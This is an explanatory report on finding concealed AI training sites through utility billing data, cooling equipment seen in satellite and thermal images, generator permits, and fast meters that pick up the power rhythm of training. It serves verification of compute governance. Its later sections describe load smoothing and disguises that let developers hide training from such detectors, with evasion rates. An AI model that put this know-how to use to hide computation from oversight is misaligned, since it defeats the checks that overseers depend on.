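A searcher should calculate the load factor from the highest meter reading, not the capacity the customer asked for, because data centres often run well below capacity. Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity* reports a Harvard-led study's estimate that 403 large American sites, with an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts, use about 82 terawatt-hours (82 billion kilowatt-hours) a year. At full capacity, they would use about 141 terawatt-hours. On the study's assumptions, these sites average only 58% of capacity, even though each may draw power quite steadily.

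### Who else draws power steadily

The table compares a typical day for six kinds of customer.

| Customer | Load over a typical day | Resemblance to an AI facility |
|---|---|---|
| Office | rises when staff arrive, falls in the evening and at weekends | slight |
| Supermarket | refrigeration day and night, with lighting and air conditioning added in opening hours | partial |
| Cold store | refrigeration day and night, more in hot weather | close |
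| Continuous-process plant | nearly flat, apart from stops for maintenance | close |
| Cryptocurrency mine | nearly flat, with sudden drops if the owner switches machines off | very close |
| Data centre | nearly flat, or slightly higher at busy times if it serves the public | the same |

An office is easy to rule out. One that draws 500 kilowatts for 60 hours a week and 100 kilowatts for the other 108 averages 243 kilowatts, so its load factor is 0.49. A minimum load factor of 0.8 would exclude it, along with most homes, schools and shops.

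The remaining customers are harder to tell apart. Koopmanschap and Barten list data centres, cryptocurrency mines, buildings with a lot of refrigeration, telephone exchanges and continuous-process factories as the main customers whose load varies little between day and night. A searcher can infer from a high load factor that something in the building runs around the clock, but that is also true of many ordinary businesses.

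Comparing a year of electricity readings with local temperatures could rule out many cold stores. Refrigeration makes up most of a cold store's load, so the load should rise on hot days. In a data centre with a PUE of 1.3, cooling and other overhead account for only 23% of the total (0.3 ÷ 1.3), and the chips need about as much power in January as in July. The comparison would not distinguish a hidden AI facility from a telephone exchange or an ordinary data centre, where electronics also account for most of the load.

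Past electricity use at the address may also help. If a warehouse drew 50 kilowatts during working hours under its last tenant and now draws a megawatt day and night, the new tenant is clearly doing something different. A new cold store would cause the same change, but an investigator could usually confirm by telephone that the tenant runs one.

Very large computing sites can also behave differently from factories. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes how the power demand of data centres and cryptocurrency mines can change rapidly, drop suddenly or oscillate, which can make it harder for operators to keep the grid stable. A one-megawatt customer is too small to cause these problems, so grid engineers would have no reason to investigate it.

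### How many customers look alike

The table summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on how the signs of a computing facility fade as it gets smaller. The numbers of data centres are Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimates, and the count in the top row is probably too low because it leaves out company-owned and Chinese sites.

| H100-equivalents | Load | Data centres at least this large, worldwide | Other customers with a similar load |
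|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines, large campuses |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | between 1,325 and 30,000 | large hospitals, hotels, cold stores, telephone exchanges, supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration |
| 100 | about 100 kW | 10,000 to 30,000 | mid-size businesses with refrigeration, telecoms equipment or round-the-clock work |

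Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a utility can see a 10-megawatt load but can't tell from its size that AI is the cause. They point out that the EIA has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. These sites average 75 megawatts each, so a 10-megawatt AI facility could easily pass for a small one. But any one utility has few customers this large and probably knows what most of them do, so an investigator could feasibly check every one whose business was unclear.

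At one megawatt there are many more candidates, and Koopmanschap and Barten again find that the amount of power does not distinguish an AI facility from a hospital or a cold store. They give only a very wide range for the number of data centres. The United States may have about 1,400 data centres designed for at least a megawatt of computing equipment, since the EIA expects about that many responses from them to a planned survey, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Hospitals, hotels and cold stores would add to that number.

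Koopmanschap and Barten find no power signature that would distinguish the facility from outside if it draws 100 kilowatts. A business with a few large refrigerators or a room of telecoms equipment can have a load that is just as large and steady. They say the United States has millions of mid-size commercial customers of this kind, citing a federal count of buildings.

"Millions" is probably too high for the number of customers who draw 100 kilowatts continuously. *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) puts American data centres' electricity use in 2023 at 176 terawatt-hours, or 4.4% of the national total. That total was therefore about 4,000 terawatt-hours, an average load of 457 gigawatts. Two million customers drawing 100 kilowatts each would account for 200 gigawatts, or 44% of that load, which leaves too little for homes, large factories and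 everyone else. A hundred thousand would account for about 2%, which is much more plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion still holds, because nobody could inspect 100,000 businesses either.

### One site among 100,000

Suppose that one hidden AI facility exists among 100,000 customers with steady loads. A searcher has a test that flags 96% of hidden facilities and wrongly flags 1% of innocent customers. These rates are assumptions, and generous ones for a test that uses only billing records. The expected number of false leads is:

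99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

The hidden facility will probably be on the list too, but each customer on the list has only about a 0.1% chance of being it. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% leaves about 100 false leads.

| False-alarm rate | False leads | Chance that a flagged customer is the hidden site | Time to check the list at one visit per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,000 | 1 in 1,040 | four years |
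| 0.1% | about 100 | 1 in 105 | five months |

Raising the share of hidden facilities the test catches from 96% to 100% would hardly help, because the test would still produce the same 1,000 false leads. The list would be just as long if no hidden facility existed, so its length is no evidence that one does.

Later searches would take less work. Most false alarms would come from lasting features of a business, such as a cold store's refrigeration, so the same customers would trigger the test again the next year. An investigator who kept a record of cleared businesses would only have to check new customers and those whose use had changed. But the first search would still take years at the higher false-alarm rate, and a project that needs a one-year training run could finish in that time.

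Finer readings might allow a better test, but other computing work can still look like training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) covers this problem for a meter that takes readings much more often than a billing meter does.

### Cooling equipment seen from above

A searcher without access to the meter can look for the chips' cooling equipment, which must remove about 10 megawatts of heat at a site that draws 10 megawatts.

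Koopmanschap and Barten find that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents has distinctive equipment. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are only economic above about 5 to 10 megawatts. Yet the computers can fit in about 2,000 square metres, where they would give off 5 kilowatts of heat per square metre of floor, around five times what full midday sunshine delivers. Cooling towers are much more common at large buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A group of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to justify a closer look.

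At 1,000 H100-equivalents, standard designs use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that sit on a roof or a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use them too. Central chillers of any kind serve 3% of American commercial buildings but 19% of commercial floor space, so they are common on larger buildings. At 100 H100-equivalents, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container with a few ordinary air-conditioning units, of a kind that cools 43% of American commercial buildings.

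Epoch AI finds AI data centres by looking for sites that combine cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A factory or warehouse might have one of these but seldom has all three. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of the county and recognised the site because its buildings matched those of an Amazon data centre they knew in Indiana.

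The method can go wrong even at very large sites. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site for cooling towers, and calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, even though a building can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less common as chips are packed more densely and produce more heat in the same space.

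The main test of how small a site satellites can find used a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to classify buildings as data centres or something else. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10-megawatt limit for satellites on this one analysis, and they acknowledge that more effort or an intelligence agency's equipment might find smaller sites.

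Four misses are weak evidence about exactly where the limit lies, because a program that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. But the pattern fits what Koopmanschap and Barten found about cooling equipment, and all four missed sites are in or near the range expected for a small private project. A searcher would also need to know how often such a program mistakes a warehouse or hospital for a data centre, because even a very low error rate would produce a long list of false matches if the program checked every building in a country.

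The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also casts doubt on searching without a known location. Satellite images are good for following construction at a known address, because the changes are large and easy to date. They are poorly suited to finding an unreported data centre, since even very large ones can look like generic industrial buildings. Smaller ones may occupy part of an existing building and show none of the usual signs.

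### Looking for the heat itself

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe thermal cameras, which detect warm surfaces, as particularly promising for finding concealed data centres. Such cameras already help show whether a known site is running. When a drone from the monitoring company SynMax flew over a 50-megawatt data-centre building in Vineland, all the rooftop cooling units were cold. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* concludes that the building was not yet operating, although its reported start date was October 2025.

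Satellites can now do this too, though less precisely. HotSat-2, a thermal satellite launched in March 2026, takes images with pixels that cover up to 3.5 metres on a side. A 2,000-square-metre building would fill about 160 pixels, enough to show where the heat comes out. A 12-metre container would be only three or four pixels long, and a warm spot that small could come from almost any building with its air conditioning on.

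Heat measurements also add little information if electricity readings are already available, because the electricity a building uses leaves it as heat. A cold store would look like such a facility on both measures, since its refrigeration machinery releases the electricity it uses as heat, together with the heat it removes from the food. Thermal images are most useful where electricity records are missing or incomplete.

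### Power that the utility does not supply

Utility records leave out electricity that customers generate on site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a serious weakness of power monitoring for facilities of every size, and it matters more now that many ordinary data centres build their own power plants.

As on-site generation becomes normal at data centres, it becomes less suspicious. As of June 2026, about 2 gigawatts of gas generators were powering four American data centres, according to Grist. Developers have proposed another 143 gigawatts of gas plants for data centres, many of which may never be built, and only about two dozen of the 74 proposed plants had an air-pollution permit for construction. The Irish Times gives a lower figure of about 100 gigawatts for announced off-grid gas plants. It also reports that an Ohio law has let some plants win approval in 45 days without a public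 hearing. Fast approvals leave searchers with fewer public documents.

But generators leave other evidence. They need fuel, which somebody has to sell and deliver. They often need an air-pollution permit, and Epoch AI finds these permits especially useful because the applications can include the address, the owner, blueprints and the capacity of each generator. A gas generator also turns much of its fuel's energy directly into heat, so the site gives off more heat than one that buys the same amount of electricity from the grid.

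The best-known example is xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. The company had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a chartered aeroplane showed 35 there in April 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. The photographs revealed them because people already knew where to look and because turbines for a site that size are large. A small generator behind a private building would be less conspicuous, since many hospitals, farms and factories have one.

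### Who holds the records

A searcher would want to start by removing every known data centre from the list of steady loads, but no US federal agency can supply a list of data centres. Federal surveys record how much electricity utilities sell to broad groups of customers, such as homes, businesses and industry, according to Grist. A hospital, a cold store and a data centre can all be counted in the same total.

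Researchers therefore have to estimate. The Harvard-led team used satellite images and building maps to confirm 403 of 675 possible sites on a commercial list, then estimated each site's electricity use from its capacity. The confirmed sites in Virginia used the equivalent of about 15% of the electricity sold in the state. Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, estimates that data centres bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. The two percentages don't cover exactly the same sales, and the study covered only large sites, but the gap suggests that a utility can identify far more data-centre load than outsiders can.

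The government has started to collect better figures. In March 2026 the EIA announced voluntary trial surveys in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area, where it had identified 196 companies with data centres (EIA, 2026). On November 27 it proposed a yearly survey, starting in 2027, of every data centre designed for at least a megawatt of computing equipment. Congress has also passed a bill that would have the EIA count computing sites in its regular survey of utilities, and the bill had gone to the president by December 2 (Patel, 2026, *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump*).

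A secret project would presumably not fill in the form, but the survey could still help a search by identifying other data centres so that they could be ruled out. The roughly 1,400 data centres that the EIA expects to answer would be only 1.4% of the 100,000 steady loads in the example above, but they would probably cause a much larger share of the false alarms, because they resemble a hidden data centre more closely than any other customers do. However, the EIA plans to publish only totals, and the proposal does not settle whether companies would have to answer. As it stands, an investigator could not use the survey to clear individual addresses.

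In Texas, even law-abiding companies have been reluctant to be identified. By early December, 95% of the projects in the governor's audit had answered its questions, but only six of more than 400 had agreed to let ERCOT publish their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thought many companies didn't want to reveal their exact locations, and it offered to publish only the county.

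Utilities have both the addresses and the readings. Without their cooperation or a court order, a government might obtain data about the grid by spying or install its own measuring devices. Wasil and colleagues discuss these methods for treaties between states and warn that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

### Which signals narrow the search

Combining two tests can greatly shorten the list if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the first test leaves 1,000 false leads, and investigators then check whether each business has an obvious use for its power. If this second test clears 95% of the innocent businesses, 50 false leads remain. If it also keeps 90% of hidden facilities on the list, the chance of catching the one in the example falls from 96% to 86%. If the first test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about five false leads would remain after the second.

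Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining power records with satellite or aerial images, and describe the two as independent. A facility in an ordinary-looking building may still draw an unusual amount of power, and one that is missing from the utility's records may still have visible cooling equipment. But the two signals are less independent for innocent businesses. Cold stores and ordinary data centres have both a steady load and a lot of cooling equipment, so many of the customers flagged by their power records would still look suspicious in the images.

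Records of what a business does should rule out more of them, since a cold store has customers and lorries and a hospital has patients. Floor area also helps, because computers use a lot of power in a small space. At the density of the 10-megawatt facility described above, a megawatt of computing would need only about 200 square metres, whereas a mall with the same load is far larger. Property records could therefore help identify buildings that use too much electricity for their size, though this works less well when a tenant occupies only part of a building.

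These combinations work better for finding larger projects. At 10 megawatts, power records and satellite images should produce a list short enough to check. Around one megawatt, a searcher would also need the weather comparison, property and business records, generator permits and, if possible, chip sellers' records of who bought what. The list might then be short enough for investigators to visit each address. Sensors near a building can also pick up noise and vibration from its fans and compressors, but Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion, not to search.

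A search that begins with electricity records is unlikely to find a 100-kilowatt facility. The records are still useful if the first lead comes from elsewhere, such as an employee or a sales record for 100 chips. If the suspected address began drawing a steady 100 kilowatts shortly after the chips arrived, that would support the suspicion. If it still drew 5 kilowatts, that would suggest the chips were somewhere else, switched off or running on power generated at the site.

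## Whether a meter can tell AI training from other work

Billing records can't distinguish an AI facility from a cold store or a telephone exchange, but a meter that records moment-to-moment changes in load might, because AI training produces a regular pattern that most other customers with steady demand probably lack. Researchers published four experiments in 2026 on recognising training from measurements of power, current or chip activity. All four had headline success rates of 96% or more, but the researchers already knew they were measuring computers.

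### Where the rhythm comes from

The chips in a large training run work in sync. Each chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change, which takes heavy arithmetic and draws a lot of power. The chips then have to combine their results before any of them can continue. During this exchange they do little arithmetic, so power use falls. It rises again when they all start the next step together. This regular rise and fall is the training cadence.

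*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) uses published measurements to model how power use varies during AI training. In the model, processors alternate between computing and exchanging data, repeating the cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Computing takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. If a facility used a megawatt for training, its load would therefore drop by about 300 kilowatts and recover roughly once a second.

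Other sources give deeper drops and slower rhythms. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, put the drop at about 80% for an H100, so a job on 50,000 chips might fall from 35 megawatts to 7. They also use a published recording in which the largest dips come about 22 seconds apart. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a range of one swing per second to one every few tens of seconds. A deeper drop should make training easier to detect, but a very slow rhythm could fall outside the range a detector searches.

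At least one utility has recorded such a rhythm from outside a data centre. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes a year of fast grid measurements by Dominion, the Virginia utility, which contained power swings that repeated about once every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first took the swings for a grid stability problem, then traced them to a data-centre workload. The rhythm can therefore be detected on the grid, at least when it comes from a large site.

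Inference usually lacks the regular rhythm of training. A server that answers many users at once produces a little of each answer at every step. Requests constantly join and leave the group, so the length of a step keeps changing. New prompts add short bursts of power use at irregular moments. The load fluctuates at many frequencies, but none of them lasts. Some inference, such as running a model through a long list of test questions, is more regular and could resemble training.

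A real training rhythm also drifts, because every chip waits for the slowest one. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow a whole run by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a meter outside a known data centre could detect training that the operator had declared as inference. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated the power readings. They simulated training with Ko and Zhu's model, to which they added drift, and wrote their own model for inference.

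A computer can break any series of readings into frequencies. A steady rhythm appears as a tall, narrow peak at the rate it repeats. The simplest test is to find the tallest peak in the whole recording. This works well if the rhythm keeps the same rate, but a drifting rhythm spreads its power over many frequencies, so its peak becomes too low to distinguish from the background.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham borrowed a better method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. Within each frame, it compares the power at every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second with the typical level in that range. It then looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each:

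score = (sum of heights along the path − sum of jumps) ÷ number of frames

The height is the natural logarithm of the power at the chosen frequency divided by the typical power. The path loses one point for every sixteenth of a hertz that its frequency changes from one frame to the next. If a training run slows down gradually, the path can follow it and lose few points. Inference may produce a high peak in one frame, but the next peak is usually at a different frequency, and the points lost in the jumps cancel the gain.

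The method classifies a recording as training when its score exceeds about 0.91, which means the path averages roughly two and a half times the typical power after the penalties. In the researchers' example, an inference recording scored 0.73. They chose the threshold so that 1% of non-training recordings would exceed it. The table gives the share of training recordings each method caught at that false-alarm rate.

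| Typical drift, in cycles per second | Path-following method | Best fixed-frequency test |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

The path-following method still caught 96% at a drift of 1.5 cycles a second, far more than the fixed-frequency test could handle. A single slow component could cause a drift of 0.1 cycles a second, about a tenth of the usual cadence. Testing a fixed-frequency detector on a short, steady run would therefore give a misleadingly good result.

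Each figure comes from 200 simulated training recordings and 200 innocent ones, so a 1% false-alarm rate means at most two innocent recordings crossed the threshold. The inference model is the weakest part of the evidence because it has not been compared with measurements. It is based on how serving software works and was deliberately made noisy, but the false-alarm rate at a real data centre could be higher or lower.

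### How fast the meter has to be

The method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, it detected only 33% of training recordings. The method detected 32% when the meter took 20 readings a second but averaged each over a full second.

Averaging causes trouble because a one-second average of a one-second cycle always contains a whole high phase and a whole low phase, so every reading comes out the same. For a smooth swing that repeats f times a second and a meter that averages over τ seconds:

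share of the swing that survives = |sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

When power use swings once a second, averaging it over half a second keeps 64% of the swing, and averaging it over a full second removes the swing completely. Two readings a second were enough partly because the simulated meter had no filter against fast changes. Many meters have such a filter and would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole frequency range.

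A 15-minute billing meter is 1,800 times too slow. The telemetry in grid control rooms, which typically gives one reading a second, is also slightly too slow. In *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used it instead to look for several substations whose loads rise and fall together, as they might if one training job ran at several sites. They tested the idea on a simulated grid with three AI data centres. It could help grid operators, but a project in a single building has no second site to compare.

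Utilities own faster instruments, such as the grid recorders Cheerla describes, which report 30 or 60 times a second. That is more than fast enough to capture the cadence of training, but the recorders are mostly installed on the high-voltage network and at the largest customers. A facility that draws between 50 kilowatts and 3 megawatts would probably not have one, so somebody would have to choose the building first and then install a fast meter there. Kimpson, Baker and Graham suggest a meter that clamps around the incoming power cable. Installing one is a modest job, but installing them at 100,000 addresses would be a very large one.

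A searcher might instead put fast meters at substations, each of which serves many customers. Dominion's recorders once picked up an oscillation of almost 15 cycles a second from an area with many data centres, and the owner of one facility confirmed that its backup power units had caused it. Nobody has shown that substation meters could detect training at a small site. In the simulations, training was still detectable when unrelated work made up half the load behind the meter, but a one-megawatt facility would make up only 5% of the load on a substation carrying 20 megawatts.

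### Experiments on single chips

The other three experiments used real hardware, but they measured individual chips or servers from close up. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second. Of these, 680 covered 17 language models, each recorded ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training. The other 250 covered 25 workloads unrelated to AI, including an idle chip.

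The program sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models not used to develop it. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters, because it spent most of that time moving data in and out of memory. This dip doesn't depend on waiting for other chips, so the program could recognise training on a single chip.

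The program worked almost as well when the researchers kept only one reading in 256. That still leaves about 39,000 readings a second, thousands of times more than a practical building meter would take. Power supplies and wiring would also blur the fine detail before the signal reached the street.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chips' own sensors in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Nvidia chips report their power, temperature, memory use and other activity to software, and the researchers collected nine such measurements once a second. Their 1,404 runs covered nine types of chip, from a laptop card to the data-centre B200, and included cryptocurrency mining, video processing and scientific calculations. Their program distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training.

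One reading a second is too slow for a building meter, but it was enough here because the program had eight other measurements besides power. Those readings come from inside the computer, so an operator who controls its software could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say their result holds only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering. A cloud company could use this method to check its customers.

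### Checking against declared work

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson tested whether a program could learn what an operator's permitted work looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. Such a program would need no examples of hidden training.

He recorded the current drawn by one H200 for 23.4 hours. The permitted activities were reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. A program that had learned only from recordings of these activities flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training he had tried to disguise. On a separate test day, he inserted 188 usable episodes of training into ordinary inference. The program detected every one, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

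That false-alarm figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chip was idle for almost all of the 8.8 hours and ran permitted inference for less than half an hour. No false alarm occurred during inference, but the true rate during inference could still be as high as about six an hour.

The method also depends heavily on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left the idle chip out of them, the program's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. An inspector would quickly notice that. But if the recordings included training, the program could fail to raise an alarm during hidden training, so an inspector would have to test it regularly with work known to be training. Recordings from a single day were also not enough, because the program then flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

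An alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. The program's alarm was on almost all the time during harmless work unrelated to AI, because nobody had declared that work. The program therefore works only at a facility whose operator has declared what its chips are doing.

| Experiment | Where the readings came from | Readings per second | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | simulated meter for a whole facility | 20 | at least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms |
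| Gargiulo and Kulp | probe on one chip's power cables | 10 million | 97% accuracy |
| Rahman and Tajdari | sensors inside the chips | 1 | 98.2% accuracy |
| Kimpson | probe on one chip's power cables | about 200,000 | at least 99.9% of training windows flagged |

### What carries over to an unknown building

Only the simulated experiment used the kind of reading that someone outside a building could get, and it relies on many chips working together. When Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured a single A100 training a model, the rhythm in its power draw was only a few watts out of about 370, or roughly 0.4%, because a lone chip has no others to wait for.

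The rhythm becomes much clearer as the number of chips grows. If the power draw of N chips rises and falls together, the combined swing is N times that of one chip, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out and grow only with the square root of N. With 1,000 chips, the rhythm is 1,000 times as large as with one, but the unrelated fluctuations are only about 32 times as large. A fast meter should therefore work best on a facility of a megawatt or more. It would be of little use against a gaming PC, and nobody has tested it on anything like the ten chips that Byrnes expects researchers to use.

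The kind of work matters as much as the size. A group that downloads a model and has many copies of it write code and plan experiments is mostly running inference, which the simulated detector classifies as innocent. Training the downloaded model further would produce a rhythm in power use, which Ko and Zhu put at 0.3 to 0.7 cycles a second, with a drop of about 80%. The simulations don't cover reinforcement learning, which alternates between producing answers and learning from them and might have a rhythm only part of the time. Finding no training rhythm therefore would not rule out an AI project in the building.

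A positive result would be more informative, particularly for customers whose billing records look most like an AI facility's. The machines in a cryptocurrency mine work independently, so they should not pause together. Telephone exchanges and ordinary data centres serve many unrelated users. Refrigeration equipment switches on and off over minutes, not seconds. None of these should have a strong rhythm at about one cycle a second, although nobody has run the detector on recordings from them.

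### Machines with a rhythm of their own

A factory's electricity demand can also rise and fall regularly, because many machines repeat the same movement all day. Power engineers already call customers with this pattern cyclic loads, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) places AI training in this existing category.

The path-following method detects a regular rhythm, whatever its cause. Kimpson, Baker and Graham ran three more elaborate detectors, which combined several such tests, on five simulated loads that were not training. One was a power controller that switched 0.4 times a second, and another was an inference server whose requests arrived in regular waves. Every detector classified each of the five loads as training at least 97% of the time.

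The searched range of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second is 18 to 102 cycles a minute, so a metal press that makes 60 strokes a minute falls in the middle of it. A piston compressor often turns several times a second, which is too fast to be confused with training, though a slow one might fall within the range. An electric arc furnace draws power erratically as the arc moves through the scrap metal, so its load should look more like inference than training. These are expectations based on how the machines work. None of the four experiments recorded a factory, so the false-alarm rate among industrial customers is unknown.

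Watching for longer would rule out most false alarms caused by random fluctuations, but a press would trigger the detector in nearly every window while it ran. Most of the remaining false leads would therefore be businesses with rhythmic machinery, and an investigator could clear many of them by phone.

The readings themselves might also help distinguish training from factory work. A press usually stops for breaks and tooling changes, and many factories close at night, whereas a training run can continue for weeks. Jensen and colleagues note that training power also drops every few minutes when the system saves a copy of the model, restarts or recovers from a fault. A detector that checked for these interruptions as well as the cadence might rule out more machinery, but it would need testing on both training and machinery.

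Since the 1980s, engineers have worked on identifying the appliances in a building from its main electricity meter. They usually compare changes in the load with a library of known appliances. A searcher could build a similar library of presses, pumps, cold stores and AI servers. Kimpson's difficulty with reference recordings from a single day suggests that this library would need many recordings of each, and more to cover the differences between factories' machines.

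### Smoothing and disguise

Some data centres remove the rhythm for reasons other than secrecy, because large swings can damage equipment and disturb the grid. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) quotes Drew Baglino, a former Tesla executive whose company makes power equipment, as saying that a one-gigawatt facility may draw 1.5 gigawatts for a split second. Southern Company, an American utility, limits swings at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second to 10 megawatts, according to Cheerla.

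Batteries, capacitors and software can reduce the swings. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that uses a battery to spread a sudden change in power over 30 seconds or more. NVIDIA has added controls to its GB200 chips that limit how quickly their power can change. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre with about 83,000 of these chips, where software removed the visible training pulses and slowed the work by less than 3%.

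No grid rule of this kind would force a small facility to smooth its load. A one-megawatt customer cannot swing by 10 megawatts, so Southern Company's limit would never affect it. But a small group that bought recent chips might get some smoothing with them. As smoothing equipment becomes standard, the lack of a rhythm in a building's power use will be weaker evidence that it isn't training AI, and having the equipment won't be suspicious.

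Some kinds of smoothing matter less than others. Jensen and colleagues report that the capacitors in NVIDIA's newer GB300 systems smooth changes lasting up to 60 milliseconds, which is too short to remove a rhythm of about one cycle a second. If a battery does the smoothing, a verifier at a declared site can put a second meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. A searcher outside an unknown building can't install a meter in either place.

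A developer could also disguise training, but most of the disguises that researchers tested either slowed it considerably or failed to hide it. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four on a single chip, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. After training on other disguises, their detector caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth in 48% to 88% of cases, and in at least 98% after they added a rule aimed at the parameter update. Rahman and Tajdari's detector did worse against adversaries who had studied how it worked, catching 43% to 87% of the disguises it had not seen before, but it caught at least 99.6% of disguised runs that used several chips.

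The most effective disguise escaped detection by the simulated building meter in 13% of runs after a full day of readings, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In a small trial on a model with only 30 million parameters, training to the same standard with this disguise took 93% more computation. The increase for a large model could be quite different. If it is similar, a group would have to run its chips for nearly twice as long or buy nearly twice as many, and either would leave more evidence in electricity and sales records.

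## How much hidden computing an energy reading can rule out

Suppose a verifier knows where a facility is, trusts the meter on its supply, and has the operator's declaration that the chips are doing harmless work. Changes in power use over time might reveal training but usually wouldn't reveal inference, so the verifier could also check whether the facility used more electricity than its declared work needs. This check requires only the total energy used over a period, which an ordinary billing meter records well.

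In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much undeclared computation could fit within such a total. They assume that the meter is perfect and that the verifier has confirmed by other means that the declared work ran. Even then, a great deal of hidden work could fit within that total, mainly because the energy a chip uses per operation varies so much.

### Why one reading fits many amounts of work

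A chip uses energy when its transistors switch, and the number that switch depends on the calculation. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes more circuitry than multiplying two 8-bit numbers. A stream of similar numbers causes less switching than a stream of very different ones. Fetching numbers from distant memory takes extra energy, and a higher supply voltage increases the energy each switch uses. A meter outside the chip records only the total energy from all these effects.

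Kimpson and colleagues measured these effects on an Nvidia A100 as it multiplied fixed-size grids of numbers in 60 combinations of number format, values and memory use.

| What varies | Ratio of highest to lowest energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 |
| The numbers themselves | 1.9 |
| Where the chip stores them | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage | about 1.5 (an estimate, not a measurement) |

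Depending on the combination, each operation took between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A verifier who knew only the energy spent on computing could therefore be wrong about the number of operations by a factor of 25. Memory use made little difference in this test because the chip was mostly doing arithmetic. It would probably matter more for work that involves more time fetching data.

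Other laboratories have found that changing only the numbers in a calculation can change power use considerably. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) reports differences of up to 67% on an A100 doing the same calculation at the same size. Gregersen and colleagues, cited in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), found changes approaching 40% on an A100 and repeated some of the experiments on an H100.

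### The energy account

The verifier can divide the measured energy into three parts:

measured energy = D × d + H × c + overhead

D is the number of declared operations and d is the average energy used per operation. H and c are the same quantities for hidden operations. Overhead is the energy the machine uses whether or not it is computing. The verifier knows D from the declaration, but knows d, c and the overhead only within ranges.

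Hidden work can only add energy, so the verifier becomes suspicious only if the total is too high. The most an honest facility could use is:

D × d(high) + overhead(high)

Hidden work can stay below this limit if the declared work and the overhead used less than the maximum. In the worst case for the verifier, both used as little as possible and the hidden operations were also as cheap as possible. Subtracting the lowest honest total from the highest, and dividing by the cost of a hidden operation, gives:

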